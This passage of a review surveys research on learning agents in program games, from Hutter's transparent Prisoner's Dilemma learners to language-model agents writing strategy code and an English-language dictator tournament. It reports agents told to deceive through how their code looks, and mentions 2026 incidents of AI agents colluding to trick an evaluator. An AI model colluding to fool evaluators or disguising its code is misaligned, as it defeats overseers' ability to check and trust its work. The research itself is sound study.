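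A *softmax* learner changes its probabilities more gradually, so it can mix its actions. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which being caught in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. It reliably learned the best policy, which is to flee two-thirds of the time, as long as its choices became decisive slowly enough. They also built a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost certainly never settles. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose each action with equal probability, but a learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away from it.

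Their last example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing rock draws every game, and no policy averages more than 0. But a learner that always plays rock discovers that paper would win, so it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. In experiments, ε-greedy learners cycled this way, with each cycle taking longer than the last. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind of learner can settle in this game, though they haven't proved it. Playing each move with equal probability would be ratifiable, but it averages −3.

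Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. When it has no good basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it judges each option by the worst result any of them allows, rather than by an average, and chooses the option whose worst result is best. In Newcomb's problem it chose the best strategy, one-boxing, and outperformed agents based on classical decision theories. The agent starts with a model of the type of environment it is in, so the result shows that a one-boxing learner can be built, but it doesn't show that a learner would work out for itself that it faces a predictor.

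### Learners that can see each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, cite an earlier experiment as showing that transparent reinforcement-learning agents fail to reach cooperation. That is only half of what it found. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, did find that simple learners end up defecting, but learners of a more sophisticated kind nearly always cooperated. (This is Adrian Hutter, not the Marcus Hutter who devised AIXI.)

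Hutter's agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma again and again, adjusting their policies after each game. Mutual cooperation pays 30 each, mutual defection 10, and exploiting a cooperator 40. Each agent can predict how its opponent will play against it, and its policy consists of four probabilities:

- that it bases its choice on a prediction of the opponent, which can't exceed 0.999;
- that it cooperates when it makes no prediction;
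- that it cooperates after predicting cooperation;
- that it cooperates after predicting defection.

GroundedFairBot, which nearly always copies the move it predicts, is one of the available policies.

A *naive* learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its own payoff if the opponent stayed the same. Two naive learners always ended up defecting. Hutter also started a pair with policies close to GroundedFairBot, and their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Against such a policy, cooperating unconditionally earns a slightly higher payoff than predicting and sometimes retaliating. Both learners therefore predict less, which gives each less reason to cooperate.

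An *opponent-aware* learner also considers how the opponent will learn. If θ_A and θ_B are the two policies and V_A is agent A's payoff, then A tries to increase

> V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η × B's next learning step)

B's next learning step depends on θ_A, so A can benefit from a policy that makes cooperation attractive for B to learn. η sets how large a step A expects B to take. When η was tiny, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected. When it was about three times the real step size, they almost always cooperated and averaged 29.8 each. An agent gained no advantage from using a larger η than its opponent.

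Results were much worse in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. If both go straight, each gets −30. A learner with η = 3 averaged 33 against one with η = 1, which averaged 9.8. With a common simplification of the formula and a large η, each learner predicted that the other would swerve, so both went straight.

Seeing the opponent's policy isn't enough for cooperation, because the learning rule also matters. Hutter's results can't show that learners would invent conditional cooperation on their own, because every agent's policy already allowed for it.

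Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a case where even naive learners cooperate. Each player chooses a single number θ, and cooperates with probability

> σ(θ_own + γ × θ_opponent)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The *coupling* γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other's number. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players start at θ = 0. Raising a player's own probability of cooperating lowers their payoff by 1.5 points per unit, and raising the opponent's increases it by 3.5. A small increase in a player's θ raises the opponent's probability γ times as much as their own, so it increases their payoff when 3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7. Selfish learners move towards cooperation above this threshold and towards defection below it.

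This doesn't contradict Hutter, because his agents could learn to stop responding to each other, while γ is fixed. In a version with neural networks, Todorov and colleagues let the agents learn the coupling too. Agents that started above the threshold reached cooperative outcomes, but those that started with no coupling didn't reliably do so, even though they could have represented the same policies. The cooperation therefore reflects the agents' starting point more than how well they choose.

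### Whether language models can read a strategy

People have found it hard to write programs that analyse an opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and played at random. Large language models can read a program more or less as a person would.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a benchmark called SPARC to measure how well language models predict a program's behavior from its source code. It contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, from 23 to 278 lines long. A model reads each one and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

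A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without understanding the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore made a *masked* version of each program, without comments or meaningful class names, and an *obfuscated* version, with random strings for all the names. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on masked code and 84.2% on obfuscated code. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original programs from 40.2% to 79.7%.

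The models did worse on the 85 programs that use random numbers, but some of those questions have no reliably correct answer. A program that defects in 5% of rounds will cooperate ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so whether it counts as cooperative depends on luck.

SPARC shows that models can follow what a program does, a skill any player in a program game needs. It doesn't show whether they respond sensibly to what they read. Every question also has the same opponent, an unconditional cooperator, so the benchmark leaves out the hardest part of program games, where each program's action depends on the other's. Newer models have since surpassed all those in this 2025 study, so its scores are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

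### Programs that language models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language-model agents write the programs. All the agents used Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In each of ten stages, an agent described a strategy in words, turned it into Python and submitted it. The two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. Before the next stage, each agent could read its opponent's last program and revise its own.

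The agents played two games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of her own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of hers. The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions:

- **Cooperative:** maximise your payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
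- **Selfish:** maximise your payoff.
- **Deceptive:** maximise your payoff, and use deception where it helps, including in how your code looks.

Agents of every type generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Deceptive agents did little better than their opponents, despite instructions to mislead them. Selfish agents were strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

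GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. Deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. After the first stage, just 9.9% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

The programs analysed their opponents' source code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of moves. The agents still read code, but between stages, while writing their programs. The later stages therefore resemble an ordinary repeated game between well-informed authors more than the kind of program game Tennenholtz described.

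Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which instructions would spread by using the average payoffs to simulate a population in which types of agents with higher payoffs become more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

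The simulation doesn't fully support Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's description of these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. It compares only three instructions, so it can't rule out that a fourth instruction, or a cleverly written program, would do better. The instructions also make much of the decision that a test of good decision-making should leave to the agent. If an agent's instructions forbid it to exploit its opponent, it hasn't made a mistake by passing up the chance, even if it scores fewer points.

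The models might also cooperate without reading each other's code. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reran an earlier study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four newer models, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Duclaux and colleagues mention 2026 incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Measuring how much reading the code contributes to cooperation would require running the same agents with and without access to each other's programs.

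### Rewriting a program in response to another

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method. In most multi-agent learning, a policy is a neural network with millions of numbers. Feeding one network's numbers into another takes a lot of computation and gives the second network little useful information. Lin and colleagues instead write policies as source code and use a language model to improve them.

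*Programmatic iterated best response* holds the other agents' code fixed while a language model rewrites one agent's program. The model revises the program using scores from test games and the results of checks on whether the code runs. Once the program is good enough, it is held fixed while the model rewrites another agent's program.

Lin and colleagues report that this method solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a grid task that requires agents to work together. These are useful tests of coordination, but they give agents little reason to exploit each other, so success doesn't show that the method would sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against DefectBot, for example, the best possible score is 1, which both FairBot and another DefectBot achieve. The score alone therefore gives a model no reason to choose FairBot, although only FairBot would cooperate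 with a better opponent later.

### Strategies in plain English

Glass's tournament replaces code with short English documents that describe how to treat other players. One player, the *dictator*, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes everything. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main judge, and Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same strategies as a check.

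Each unit is worth less to a player who already has many, so sharing costs the dictator much less than it benefits the recipient. An entrant can afford to share with five others for each additional player it persuades to share with it. Each of the nine strategies met all nine, including a copy of itself. Five of them did as follows:

| Strategy | Shares with | Receives from | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
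| Mirror: share with those who would share with me | 8 | 8 | 1st |
| Coalition: share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 3 | 7 | 2nd |
| Chivalry: treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 3rd |
| Generous: always share | 9 | 5 | 8th |
| Selfish: always take | 0 | 1 | 9th |

Conditional cooperators beat both unconditional strategies. Mirror is similar to FairBot but written in plain English. Chivalry and PrudentBot both look at how others treat a third party, but PrudentBot does this to check whether it can get away with exploiting another agent, while Chivalry does it to protect agents that are easy to exploit.

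Glass judges the fairness of these documents with a test much like the swap test for programs. He calls a strategy *extensional* if it treats any two opponents alike whenever they give and receive the same treatment in the tournament. A strategy that responds to labels, style or keywords is *intensional*. The tournament bans secret handshakes, which are phrases that let allies recognise each other. This ban would exclude an English version of CliqueBot.

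The ranking depends heavily on which strategies enter. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it, and it would do much better in a field of nine where most entrants were generous. The language model didn't choose any of the strategies or have anything to gain, so its decisions show how it interprets a rule, not how well it would choose for itself.

The model's interpretation matters most when two copies of Mirror meet. As with two FairBots, both sharing and both taking look consistent, but here no theorem determines which outcome occurs. The judge decided that they share, though nothing in either document required that result.
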